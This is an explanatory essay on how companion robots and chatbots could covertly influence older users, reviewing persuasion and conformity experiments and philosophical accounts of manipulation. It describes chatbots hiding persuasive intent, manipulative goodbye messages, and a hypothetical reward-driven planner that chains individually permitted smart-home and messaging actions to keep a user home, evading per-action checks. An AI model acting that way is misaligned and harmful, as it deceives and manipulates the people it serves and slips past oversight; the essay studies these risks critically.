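The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the study had no comparison group that made its second decision without hearing from the robot. Some participants may have made a small change just to be polite. Pepper's software also misheard at least part of 92 of the 234 things people said, although its reply usually made sense. In one conversation the robot kept arguing after two clear refusals, and in two others it didn't argue even though it had been instructed to.

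How certain a robot appears can also affect how well it persuades. In *Sense and Sensibility*, Gonzalez-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) asked 40 high-school students eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits. A robot argued for the right answer to six questions and the wrong answer to two. It used its words, tone of voice and face to appear certain, neutral or uncertain.

Students agreed with the robot 94% of the time when it appeared certain, 83% when it was neutral and 71% when it was uncertain. Not all of this agreement was persuasion, since on most questions a student who knew the subject would have agreed with the robot anyway. But the researchers estimate that the robot caused 75% of the students to perform differently than expected, better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Students who had used language models more were more likely to follow the robot,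 especially on the two easiest questions it got wrong.

This gives a companion robot a simple way to influence someone without changing the facts. The robot could recommend the card evening in a confident voice and mention a club at the local library in a hesitant one. Ruth might remember both suggestions but not notice the difference in tone.

### Exercise, diet and medication

The same abilities can help people do things they already want to do. Of the 39 health studies in the review by Xu and colleagues, 22 were about physical activity, nine about food and drink, and two about medication. The rest covered other behaviour, such as hand sanitising, or several kinds at once.

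Most of these robots tried to influence people openly. They gave feedback on performance in 23 studies, explained how to do an exercise in 19, and explained how a behaviour affects health in 12. In a six-week trial in senior housing, a robot called a caregiver by video if a resident missed a dose of medicine. Such a robot does not need to hide its purpose, because the resident can see why it is asking about the medicine.

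The review describes strategies and research methods but does not estimate an average benefit. In twenty of the studies, researchers asked participants about their motivation, such as whether they felt more willing to exercise. A positive answer is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a record of what the person does over the following months.

A more careful experiment compared giving reasons with appealing to a relationship. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) had 135 people, most of them young adults, sit and play a guessing game with Misty, a small robot with large eyes and a childlike voice. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. After about ten minutes, it announced a five-minute break and asked the participant to stand up and walk around.

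Some participants heard that walking would make the robot happy or mean a lot to it, while others heard that active breaks are good for their health. Those who heard about the robot's feelings stayed active for an average of 207 seconds, compared with 164 for those who heard about health. In the robot group, 25 of 68 people stayed active for the whole break, compared with 12 of 67 in the health group. Nearly everyone stood up, with no significant difference between the groups. No group heard a plain request without a reason, so the experiment cannot show how much either appeal added.

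The result also contradicts an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which people only watched videos of the robot. Appeals to the relationship were less effective there than health information, and viewers found them less appropriate and more threatening to their freedom. The viewers saw several strategies and could compare them, which may explain part of the difference. People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to a robot in front of them. If so, Ruth's opinion of an appeal she reads about in a brochure may reveal little about how it will affect her at home.

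### Does a relationship make a robot more persuasive?

The evidence so far does not support the idea that a companion robot becomes more influential over the months. We would expect it to if people responded to robots as they do to other people, since they tend to follow advice from friends and partners more readily than advice from strangers.

In the sitting experiment, 66 participants came back a week later, played a similar game and heard a similar request. Xu and colleagues found that the robot influenced them less this time. Average activity fell from 223 to 165 seconds among those who heard an appeal to the relationship, and from 174 to 115 seconds among those who heard health information. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. The researchers suggest that the novelty had worn off, or that people felt less need to be polite to a robot they had already met.

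Participants' relationship with the robot barely changed. Their average attachment to it fell from 4.33 to 4.04 on a seven-point scale, and their sense of closeness stayed about the same. On a 100-point scale from "complete stranger" to "close friend", the average rose by less than 5 points. The researchers stopped inviting people back after this, so the final comparison between the two appeals uses only first meetings.

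One result does fit the idea that attachment matters. Among people who heard health information, those who felt more attached to the robot stayed active longer. The same was not true of those who heard an appeal to their relationship with the robot, many of whom were already active for most of the break. But the researchers did not control how attached people became, and people who warm to a robot quickly may also tend to do as others ask.

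Two sessions with nearly the same script may be too few for a bond to form. In a longer study, *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), residents of two retirement villages had eight sessions over four weeks with a Pepper robot that acted as a learning companion. The analysis covered 14 people aged 61 to 90. Their attachment ranged from low to medium and did not appear to change over time. Whether the robot displayed emotions made no clear difference.

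This is reassuring for people who fear that older adults will quickly become dependent on an emotional robot. But the study was small, and it measured attachment rather than whether anyone followed the robot's advice. The robot was also present only to give lessons, whereas ElliQ's owners live with theirs, and some talk about it as they would about a housemate.

In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues with text chatbots, people became more eager for AI companionship while the chatbots' initial appeal faded. A robot could therefore become harder to give up without becoming more persuasive, or the reverse. Measuring only attachment, or only how often people comply, would not reveal this.

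### Influence that people notice and influence they miss

Noticing an attempt at influence is different from resisting it, so *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with warnings about manipulative chatbots, measures the two separately. Participants could flag a suspicious message, and the experiment also recorded whether the message affected their decision.

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues also tested two other versions of the persuasive chatbot. In one, they warned participants in advance and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the other, they told the chatbot to hide its intention. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of those answers that were correct, counting participants who had noticed no bias as zero.

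| Version of the chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, with no warning or label | 61% | 18% |
| Persuasive, with a warning and labels | 56% | 35% |
| Persuasive, with instructions to hide it | 41% | 10% |

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, even though more people could identify the promoted books. Hiding the intention made the influence harder to notice but also weaker. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so concealment roughly halved the effect, from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. A company that wanted to influence people secretly would therefore have less influence, at least with the models in this experiment.

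Most participants did not notice the persuasion. Only 22% reported a bias when the chatbot persuaded them without a label, and 15% when it was told to hide its aim. Those who did notice could usually name the books it was promoting.

Sabour and colleagues found a similar lack of suspicion. They did not ask participants about hidden motives, but some raised the subject themselves. In product decisions, 13% of those using the simpler manipulative chatbot did so, compared with 29% of those using the one that had a list of techniques. In emotional decisions, no more than 10% did. The list of techniques made the chatbot more conspicuous but did not make it more effective. These figures probably understate how many people were suspicious, because some may have had doubts and not mentioned them.

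Obvious manipulation can backfire. In a separate experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read one of the goodbye messages and rated it. Neediness and the imaginary grab at the arm made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The curiosity message, which had kept people in the chat longest, did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Software that learned from how long people stay and whether they cancel would tend to use that message more often than the cruder ones.

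People sometimes do not recognise a robot's influence even when they hear every word it says. In the sitting experiment, participants rated how much the robot had threatened their freedom, for instance by trying to manipulate them. The average was about 2.5 out of 7 for both kinds of appeal, although one had kept people standing longer. In the pilot by Vonschallen and colleagues, a woman who said that Pepper was not persuasive at all had followed all three of its suggestions. She was one person in a small study, but her case shows why asking owners whether their robot influences them is not a reliable test.

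### From short experiments to years at home

Most of these results come from studies in which people met the robot only once. Among the health studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies involved a single interaction. The longest study, in a rehabilitation centre, had 119 sessions over three to six months. These conditions are very different from living with a robot for four years, as one ElliQ user has.

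Short experiments may exaggerate a robot's influence. The robot is still a novelty, people in a laboratory tend to cooperate, and they have little reason to refuse a request to stand up for five minutes or pick a different free book. Ruth can ignore her robot, turn it off or complain about it to her daughter, and after a few disappointing card evenings she would have good reason to distrust its invitations.

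These experiments may also underestimate a robot's influence. A robot at home can try again after a refusal, and its software can learn which approach works on its owner. Suppose a suggestion has a 20% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This calculation only illustrates how a weak influence can matter if it has many opportunities. Real attempts would not be independent, because people get tired of repeated requests, as the second session of the sitting experiment suggests, and software that learns from each refusal could improve its chances.

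The participants also differ from many owners. The health experiment with Misty mostly involved people in their twenties, and Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition to avoid harming them. That was right, but it leaves out many of the people companies make companion robots for. Among those who did take part, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful product. It is reasonable to worry that someone who is lonely, ill or grieving would be more susceptible, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

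Volunteers also know that they are in a study. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives, learned from the consent form that they might read "mild persuasive language" and that the researchers would explain more at the end. This may have made some of them warier, while others may have trusted the chatbot more because a research team was responsible for it. Nobody would warn Ruth before an ordinary Sunday evening with the robot, or explain afterwards what it had been trying to do.

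In a better test, researchers would randomly give people one of two robots that differ only in how they make suggestions, then follow them at home for a year or more. The researchers could record what the owners did, what they noticed, and whether they still approved once they knew how the robot had chosen its suggestions. Existing experiments make it plausible that a robot could talk Ruth into one card evening. By the fiftieth invitation, she might trust the robot more than she did at first, or she might have stopped listening to it. No experiment has run long enough to show which is more likely.

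## How a robot could act together with other devices and people

So far, Ruth's robot has used only its own voice, screen and body to influence her. It could also change the room around her, have a second robot back up a suggestion, or prompt her daughter to ring at a particular moment.

### What coordinated action requires

Suppose Ruth says she is going to bed and the robot should light her way. This takes five things:

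- **A channel.** The robot needs a way to send commands to the lamps, usually over the home's Wi-Fi and often through a hub, which connects products from different makers.
- **A shared record of the situation.** Some software has to keep track of where Ruth is, which lamps are on and which have lost their connection.
- **A plan divided into steps.** The hall light should come on before the living-room light goes off.
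- **Permission to act.** Ruth, or whoever set up the system, must have allowed the robot to control the lamps.
- **Feedback on the result.** The hall lamp has to confirm that it is on. Otherwise the robot may switch off the living-room light and leave Ruth in the dark.

The same list applies when the robot works through a person. If it asks Ruth's daughter to call Ruth, the channel is a text message, the permission is Ruth's agreement that the robot may contact her daughter, and the feedback is whether the phone rings.

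### Lights, heating, screens and phones

Smart-home products have offered simple coordination for years. With an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, an owner can set up a fixed routine in which one phrase dims the lights, turns down the heating and starts music.

A language model can instead work out the steps from a request such as "get the house ready for visitors". *SimuHome* (2025) tested 18 models as smart-home agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions, and sorted their errors by cause. An agent may misread conditions in the home, misinterpret what the user wants, operate the wrong device, leave out a step or get the timing wrong. It may also fail to detect the contradiction that makes a request impossible.

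*SMH-Bench* (2026) describes such failures. In one case, a user asked an agent to start an electric water heater. The agent found the right heater and looked up the command, which required a working mode, an amount of water and a temperature, but it sent only the mode and the system rejected the command. In another case, the agent correctly identified what the user wanted from several devices but reached its limit on actions before finishing.

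In real homes, devices also go offline and routines fail halfway. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) argues that earlier tests didn't cover such failures enough. It adds a small set of tasks in which an agent must recover from a failed automation or respond to something abnormal, such as a power spike.

These weaknesses matter most when Ruth depends on the result, such as a warm bedroom in January. They protect her less against influence, because dimming a lamp takes one simple command, and if one step of a plan to influence her fails, the others may still work. A companion robot would need only a connection to the hub to support its suggestions with the lights and heating. There is no sign that ElliQ or Eiliko does this.

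### Conformity to a group of robots

Few homes have several companion robots, so the evidence on groups comes mainly from laboratories. Much of the research follows a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. He put each participant in a group and asked everyone which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members of the group were working for him, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds, even though the right answer was clear. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) cautions that his participants were all young white male students in the conservative America of the early 1950s, and that some later attempts to repeat the result failed.

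In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test with three small humanoid robots, which gave the wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. The 20 adults who sat with the robots did about as well as 20 who took the test alone. Another 20 adults sat with three people who gave the same wrong answers, and they conformed to the group, making significantly more mistakes.

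Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. The 22 who sat with them made more mistakes than the 21 who worked alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had given the robots a role in the experiment. A robot at home may have similar authority if a child's parents bought it and tell the child to listen to it.

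Adults conformed too in other experiments. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) found that participants conformed to a group of robots in 29% of cases, compared with 6% in a control group. Many stopped conforming after the robots chose a wrong answer. In a later experiment, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots, and concluded that people conformed both because they thought the robots might be right and because they felt pressure to agree.

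In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 adults which of two words better described each of a set of pictures, chosen to fit both words about equally well. Participants could change their answers after two talking robot heads gave theirs. They changed 23% of their answers when both robots disagreed with them, but no more than 3% when only one did. The sample was tiny and came from a single university building, but Asch also found that people conform much less when even one member of the group disagrees with the rest. If two robots recommended the card evening to Ruth, a carer who said "I wouldn't bother" could undo much of their effect.

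### Why one robot sometimes persuades better than several

*Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) found instead that a single robot persuaded people better than a group did, and that the small robot Nao did better than the taller Pepper. Its 73 participants imagined needing a pick-me-up between university classes, read about two fictional energy drinks and chose one. One or more robots then gave them a sales talk that depended on their choice, and they chose again. An earlier experiment, *Effect of number of robots on perceived persuasion and competence*, also used Nao, Pepper and a choice between two drinks, and the single robot again did better. The two studies may share participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

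These results contradict the conformity experiments less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Vollmer and colleagues compared three robots with none and did not test whether one robot would have influenced the children just as much. The drinks experiments compared one robot with several, so they cannot show whether people would have resisted a group of robots altogether.

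The tasks also put different kinds of pressure on people. In the line test, each robot gives an answer, and the participant has to contradict all of them aloud. In the drinks experiment, the robots were selling something, and a second seller may only make the sales pitch seem pushier. Participants recorded their choice in an online survey, and according to Vollmer and colleagues, people who write their answers down privately tend to resist group pressure.

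Chance may also have played a part. The 2024 study divided its 73 participants between different numbers and sizes of robot, so a few people could have changed the result. To settle the question, researchers would have to test both children and adults, and have one robot and three robots say the same words.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues, one of them self-driving cars, with one, three or five chatbots, keeping the arguments the same. When three chatbots disagreed with a participant, the participant's opinion moved towards theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one chatbot, it moved 0.16 points away. Five chatbots had no more effect than three, and more participants rejected their arguments. The difference between one and three chatbots was significant for only one of the two issues.

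A larger group of chatbots did not make the arguments seem more accurate, but it made participants feel more pressure to fit in. One participant compared the five chatbots to a "high school clique". If robots have a similar effect, a second robot could strengthen a suggestion in one situation and spoil it in another.

Younger participants were more easily influenced in some of Song and colleagues' comparisons, which fits the results with children. None of these experiments focused on people Ruth's age, so they are little help in predicting how she would react to a group.

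Robots could also influence someone without addressing them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment by Kaneko and colleagues in which people watched a humanoid robot persuade another artificial agent. Watching this had a larger effect on how much they liked the topic than direct persuasion did. Ruth might similarly overhear one robot talk another into trying the card evening.

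### How people react when robots exchange information

Robots can coordinate over a network without any outward sign, whereas people usually have to speak or gesture. In *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023) compared two robots passing on information silently, in beeps, and in ordinary language. Participants trusted the robots less and felt more excluded when the robots beeped than in either other condition. They apparently disliked hearing an exchange they couldn't understand.

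A maker that wants people to trust its robots therefore has a reason to avoid beeps. Silence is the easiest alternative, but it hides the coordination. Ordinary language also avoided the loss of trust in this experiment. A robot could tell Ruth that it is going to message her daughter, and the experiment gives no reason to think she would trust it less.

The way a robot coordinates with other devices and people can be clear to one person but not to another. *ESSbots* (2026) describes a prototype in which teenagers in separate rooms sent each other messages through a group of small robots. Participants who had used the robots before found it harder to communicate with newcomers, who did not know the signals the others had developed. Similarly, Ruth might understand a robot's movement that her carer does not.

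People may also see a conspiracy in very simple behaviour. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people gamble for chocolate coins with two robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. The "dealer" appeared to shuffle three cards on a tablet, and the "advisor" showed the participant which one to choose. For half the participants, the advisor was right nine times and wrong in the last round, which was double or nothing. The two robots then turned to each other and made a celebratory movement.

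Of these 24 participants, 16 said in interviews that the robots had worked together to deceive them. The group also ended up with more negative attitudes towards robots in general than those whose advisor was always right. Some of this difference may have come from losing, because people with the honest advisor won the last round if they followed its advice. Still, the result suggests that a maker could lose a lot of trust if owners discovered or merely suspected hidden coordination.

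### Influence through relatives and carers

Companion robots on sale already act through other people to some extent, as ElliQ does when it alerts a relative. Such alerts can be very useful, for example when someone has fallen or missed their medication.

It could also be an effective way to influence an adult. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, adults conformed to people but not to robots. Pusceddu and colleagues cite research in which members of mixed teams preferred to follow other people over robots. A robot might therefore influence Ruth more through her daughter than through a second robot. But this is an inference from experiments with strangers, and family members may influence each other differently.

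A robot can influence a relative by what it reports, when it reports it and what it suggests. Suppose Ruth comes home from an outing tired and cheerful, and the robot tells her daughter, "Ruth was tired after going out today." The message is true but leaves out that Ruth was cheerful. After several such messages, her daughter may start urging Ruth to take things easy. Her daughter would be sincere, and Ruth would have good reason to trust her, but neither would know that the robot's selection of facts had led to the advice.

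Exclusion by robots may even make people more responsive to a human request. Heimann Saadon and colleagues describe an experiment by Erel and colleagues in which two robots tossed a ball mostly to each other and left the participant out. Excluded participants were afterwards more compliant with another person. In a home with two robots, a badly designed game could have this effect without anyone planning it.

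A plan that depends on people can easily fail. Ruth's daughter may be in a meeting when the message arrives, or may have stopped reading the robot's messages after too many false alarms. Unlike a lamp, she can also check what the robot tells her. If she asks about the outing and hears that her mother loved it, the robot's account loses its effect. A family that often talks without the robot's help is harder to influence in this way.

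### Four harmless steps

Suppose a card club meets at Ruth's local library on Thursdays at seven, at the same time as the online card evening run by the robot's maker. Ruth has not decided whether to go to the library. If she does, she has to leave home at half past six. The robot's objective is minutes of use, and it takes four steps:

1. At half past four, it remarks that the evening will be cold and wet, which is true.
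2. At five, it dims the living-room lamps and turns the heating up by one degree. Ruth has allowed it to control both for her comfort.
3. At half past five, it suggests an hour-long programme about gardens, which she loves.
4. At six, it sends her daughter a message to say that Ruth is at home and would probably enjoy a call at half past six. This is also true.

Ruth's daughter phones just as the programme ends. By the time they hang up, it is too late to go to the library, and the robot mentions that the online card evening is about to start.

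Each step has only a small effect. Suppose Ruth has a 40% chance of staying in without any of the steps, and each step multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds are the chance that she stays in divided by the chance that she doesn't, so they start at 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

- One step raises the odds to 1, which is a 50% chance.
- All four steps multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. This raises them to about 3.4, which is a 77% chance.

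These numbers are invented, and real actions might interfere with each other. But the example shows how checking each action separately can fail. A rule that blocked any action that would shift Ruth's choice by more than 15 percentage points would allow all four, because none adds more than 10.

Ordinary permissions are much cruder than such a rule. They typically let an app control a particular lamp or send messages to a particular contact. The system checks each command separately, so it allows any plan whose steps are each permitted. It doesn't take into account the library, when Ruth has to leave, or the maker's interest in the card evening.

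Ruth could refuse some of the permissions, but she would lose useful help. If she had an early hospital appointment on Friday and had asked the robot to help her have a quiet night, the same four steps could be just what she wanted. Someone would need to know the whole sequence and its purpose to tell the two evenings apart. But the records may be spread across the lamp maker, the television service and the phone company, none of which has any reason to be suspicious.

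### Who makes the plan?

A designer could write the Thursday sequence by hand. The instructions would then contain evidence that a person had decided the robot should keep Ruth at home. An intruder with the kind of access that Azdoufal had to Eiliko might add such a sequence to every robot of one model.

A planning system could also arrive at the sequence by itself. Its designers would give it an objective, a list of permitted actions and a way to predict their results. For a plan of four steps, it would then look for the actions a₁ to a₄ on the list that maximise

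E[r | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄]

This is the same expected reward as before, but for a sequence of actions instead of one. Suppose Ruth uses the robot for 120 minutes if she stays in and not at all if she goes out. With no steps, the expected use is 0.40 × 120 = 48 minutes. With one step it is 60 minutes, and with all four about 93. The system therefore chooses all four, although its code contains nothing about the library. Nobody could have approved every plan in advance, because even 20 permitted actions allow 160,000 sequences of four.

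Products on sale already run routines written by a designer or owner, and in research tests language models plan tasks for several devices. A planner that combines lamps, programmes and relatives to steer a person's decision is technically conceivable, but no experiment described so far has demonstrated one. It would have to predict how both Ruth and her daughter would react, which is much harder than starting a water heater. But it could begin with rough predictions and improve them by recording which Thursdays Ruth stayed in.

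The difference also affects what a maker must do to stop the influence. The maker can simply delete a sequence that a designer wrote. But if a planner found the sequence and the maker only forbids the robot to dim the lamps on Thursdays, the planner will search for the next best permitted sequence, perhaps with soft music instead, because its objective still rewards keeping Ruth at home. Williams and colleagues saw a similar switch when they filtered harmful conversations out of the training in their booking experiment.

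## When hidden influence violates a person's autonomy

A robot that keeps Ruth away from the library so that she uses it more is easy to condemn. Influence is harder to judge when it benefits her, when she can see it, or when everything the robot tells her is true. Three cases bring out what philosophers disagree about:

- **Secret exercise.** Ruth's doctor wants her to walk more, and she agrees that she should. Without telling her, the robot plays brisk music after lunch and suggests a walk at times when she has tended to say yes.
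- **Open guilt trip.** The robot tells Ruth that her daughter worries when she sits all day, and that it will be sad if she stays in. Ruth recognises the guilt trip at once, but goes for a walk anyway.
- **Hidden commission.** Ruth asks which walking shoes to buy. The robot recommends a pair and truthfully describes them as light and waterproof. It doesn't mention that its maker earns a commission on them, or that its software considered only shoes that pay one.

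### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how they decide. The person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by thinking about what affected them. Some vulnerabilities are common, such as a tendency to stick with a default, and others are personal, such as Ruth's habit of saying yes on Sunday evenings.

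The secret exercise fits this definition if the software picks moments when Ruth is easily swayed. The hidden commission also fits if her trust in the robot counts as a vulnerability. The open guilt trip does not fit, because once Ruth recognises the influence, she can take it into account like any other. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones.

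In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that recognising an influence is often not enough to resist it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she goes to New York. Although his tactic is obvious, she cancels the trip.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If Ruth saw through the robot's tactic on Tuesday but missed it on Wednesday, the same words would be manipulation only on Wednesday. She might then seem partly to blame for being manipulated, and governments might teach people to be vigilant instead of regulating the companies. Counting every attempt at hidden influence as manipulation would solve this problem, but the definition would still exclude guilt trips that nobody tried to hide.

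Other philosophers focus on what the influence does to a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several such accounts. Joel Rudinow (1978) defines manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. Others define it as pressure that falls short of force, as when a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset if they refused. Still others define it as getting someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt.

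The guilt trip qualifies under most of these accounts. Some guilt might be appropriate if Ruth's daughter does worry, but there is no good reason to think the robot will be sad. The hidden commission counts as deception if Ruth takes the advice to be impartial and the maker relies on that. The secret exercise is the hardest to classify. If Ruth says yes after lunch because she feels rested, the robot has merely picked a convenient time, but if she is too drowsy to argue, it is exploiting a weakness.

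Klenk himself defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. Someone manipulates Ruth if they want her to do something and choose a method without caring whether it helps her see her reasons for doing it. They may care deeply about her health and still manipulate her into walking. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because manipulators can plan carefully.

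This account suits software that learns, because such software picks the action with the highest expected reward, whether or not that action gives Ruth a reason to act. It might give her an accurate weather forecast today and play music tomorrow because each had the higher score. Perhaps nobody at the company intended it to exploit her Sunday evenings, so a definition of manipulation that requires intention has trouble covering this case. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes such "unwitting manipulation" more likely. On Klenk's account, the influence is manipulative if the company wanted more walks, or more minutes of use, and was indifferent to how the software got them.

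The drawback is that the account is very broad. It includes parents who trick a small child into going to bed, and Klenk accepts that such manipulation is often permissible. On his account, then, an act can be manipulation without being wrong.

| Case | Hidden influence | Deception or exploited weakness | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret exercise | Manipulation, if the timing exploits a vulnerability | Manipulation only if the timing exploits a weakness | Manipulation, if the software uses whatever gets her walking |
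| Open guilt trip | At most a failed attempt | Manipulation, if it plays on a weakness or causes misplaced guilt | Manipulation, if the robot uses guilt only because it works |
| Hidden commission | Manipulation, if it exploits her trust | Manipulation, because she wrongly takes the advice to be impartial | Manipulation, if any pitch that sold the shoes would have done |

Of the three cases, the hidden commission comes closest to counting as manipulation on every account. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some doubt that one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify what is troubling about an influence. The shoe advice is troubling because Ruth doesn't know whose interests it serves, and the guilt trip is troubling because refusing would make her feel bad for no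 good reason.

### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy in two ways. It can lead people towards goals they have not chosen, and it can make them act for reasons that are not their own. So the secret exercise would harm Ruth even though she wants to walk more. They compare it to the case of someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and finds it gone overnight. The person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can justify this harm, for example when someone's life is in immediate danger, but they expect such cases to be rare.

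Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that prompts its users to question habits and social expectations. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, yet the app seems to have too much power over her life. If a person can be manipulated without losing autonomy, researchers cannot infer the loss from the manipulation and need separate evidence of it.

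Readers may disagree about whether the app manipulates Cordula, since it encourages her to reflect. But the reply is useful because it distinguishes a single decision from the lasting ability to run one's life. Secretly prompting Ruth to take one walk interferes with one decision but probably leaves that ability intact.

The hidden commission interferes more seriously with a single decision. Ruth judges the shoes assuming that the robot looked for the best pair for her, and she cannot correct that assumption. The secret exercise at least serves a goal she has accepted, and telling her about it might not change her mind. With the guilt trip, she can see what is happening and refuse, though this protects her less if it happens every day.

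### The case for robot nudges

If a robot can influence Ruth anyway, it might as well help her do what she wants. Calboli, in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, cites work by Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin that presents robot nudges as a promising way to make individuals and society better off. For example, a nudge could help Ruth go for a walk after lunch, when she wants to walk but often stays in her armchair.

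Defenders of nudges also point out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a robot that suggests a walk has to suggest it at some time of day. They argue that the robot may as well choose the time that works best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded underground train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, Ruth's robot has to speak at some time, but that doesn't justify picking the moment when she is least able to think. It could instead suggest the walk at a time she has chosen.

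Some nudges help people think, such as Calboli's example of a cooling-off period before a decision that others have often regretted. Other nudges rely on habits of mind that people rarely notice, such as the tendency to keep a vaccination appointment that someone else has booked for them. A robot can use both kinds, and because it has a body, it can also change the surroundings. Calboli imagines one that rearranges the pantry. If Ruth's robot did this, she might eat more fruit without ever realizing that the robot had influenced her.

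Another objection is that a robot's nudges may serve goals its owner doesn't share. Calboli describes Borenstein and Arkin's 2015 paper as being about nudging people towards social justice, and their 2016 paper, *Nudging for good*, is about empathy and charitable behaviour. These aims are admirable, but a robot that nudges Ruth to give more to charity is acting on someone else's idea of how she should improve, whereas one that nudges her to walk is helping with something she has accepted. Calboli notes that Borenstein and Arkin also discuss how much control people should have over the aims of such nudges.

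The usual remedy for hidden nudges is to tell people about them, but Calboli points out that a robot can also adjust how much it discloses. A cafeteria poster gives everyone the same explanation, whereas a robot that recognises faces can tell one person a lot and another very little. It can also measure how each explanation changes the nudge's effect, and so find the mix of nudging and openness that works best on each person.

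Suppose Ruth agrees to walk 60% of the time when the robot simply suggests it, 58% when it adds that her doctor recommended walking, and 35% when it adds that it chose this moment because she rarely refuses after lunch. Software rewarded for getting her to walk would soon drop the last explanation, even though only that one reveals how the robot influences her, and she would hear only explanations that made little difference to what she did.

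Calboli thinks the same measurements could also benefit Ruth by revealing which surroundings help her walk. Ruth could then arrange those surroundings herself, perhaps by leaving her shoes at the door. But people who feel watched may react against what they see as a threat to their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. They might do the opposite of what the robot suggests or avoid the robot altogether. Constant explanations could also annoy them.

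Andriella and colleagues think a robot may influence people if it helps them towards their own goals, does so openly, and lets them refuse with a proper understanding of what they are refusing. The secret exercise meets only the first condition. It would come much closer to meeting the other two if the robot told Ruth once, in plain words, that it picks times when she tends to agree, and let her switch this off.

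### When others decide what is good for her

So far, Ruth has agreed that she should walk more. Paternalism means restricting or steering people for their own good when they have not agreed or have refused.

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, discussed such conflicts with 21 focus groups in the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were people aged 62 to 95, professional carers, and relatives or friends who provided unpaid care. They talked about four invented robot owners, including:

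- Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. She likes the robot's reminders to take her antibiotics, but resists its efforts to get her moving, which would help the ulcers heal. She also misleads her nurse about how much she moves.
- Louis, who is 75, plays online poker with the robot's help and won't let it alert his family when he falls. His family want to reprogram it to stop the poker and report the falls.

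Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers can limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. If Marie's ulcers get worse, she may lose far more freedom than she would from a few unwelcome prompts. They also think a care robot's role in keeping people safe should take priority over its role as a companion.

Older people were divided. One said that Louis was in charge of his own money, while another said the family deserved consideration because the children would have to "pick up the pieces". Older people were also the group most willing to let a robot monitor someone's health and report to professionals, though some called this "unethical" or "Big Brother-ish". A professional carer warned that when children force a device on their parents, the parents may use nothing at all.

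These views are weaker evidence than they may seem because participants came largely from the research project's existing panels. They were also discussing invented people, and it is easier to accept a restriction on Louis's poker playing than on one's own.

The robot's influence in these cases is also mostly open. Marie can hear the robot telling her to raise her leg, so she can resist. One can accept that carers may sometimes push an older person openly without accepting that a robot may steer them secretly. Jenkins and Draper want everyone to agree the terms of the robot's use in advance.

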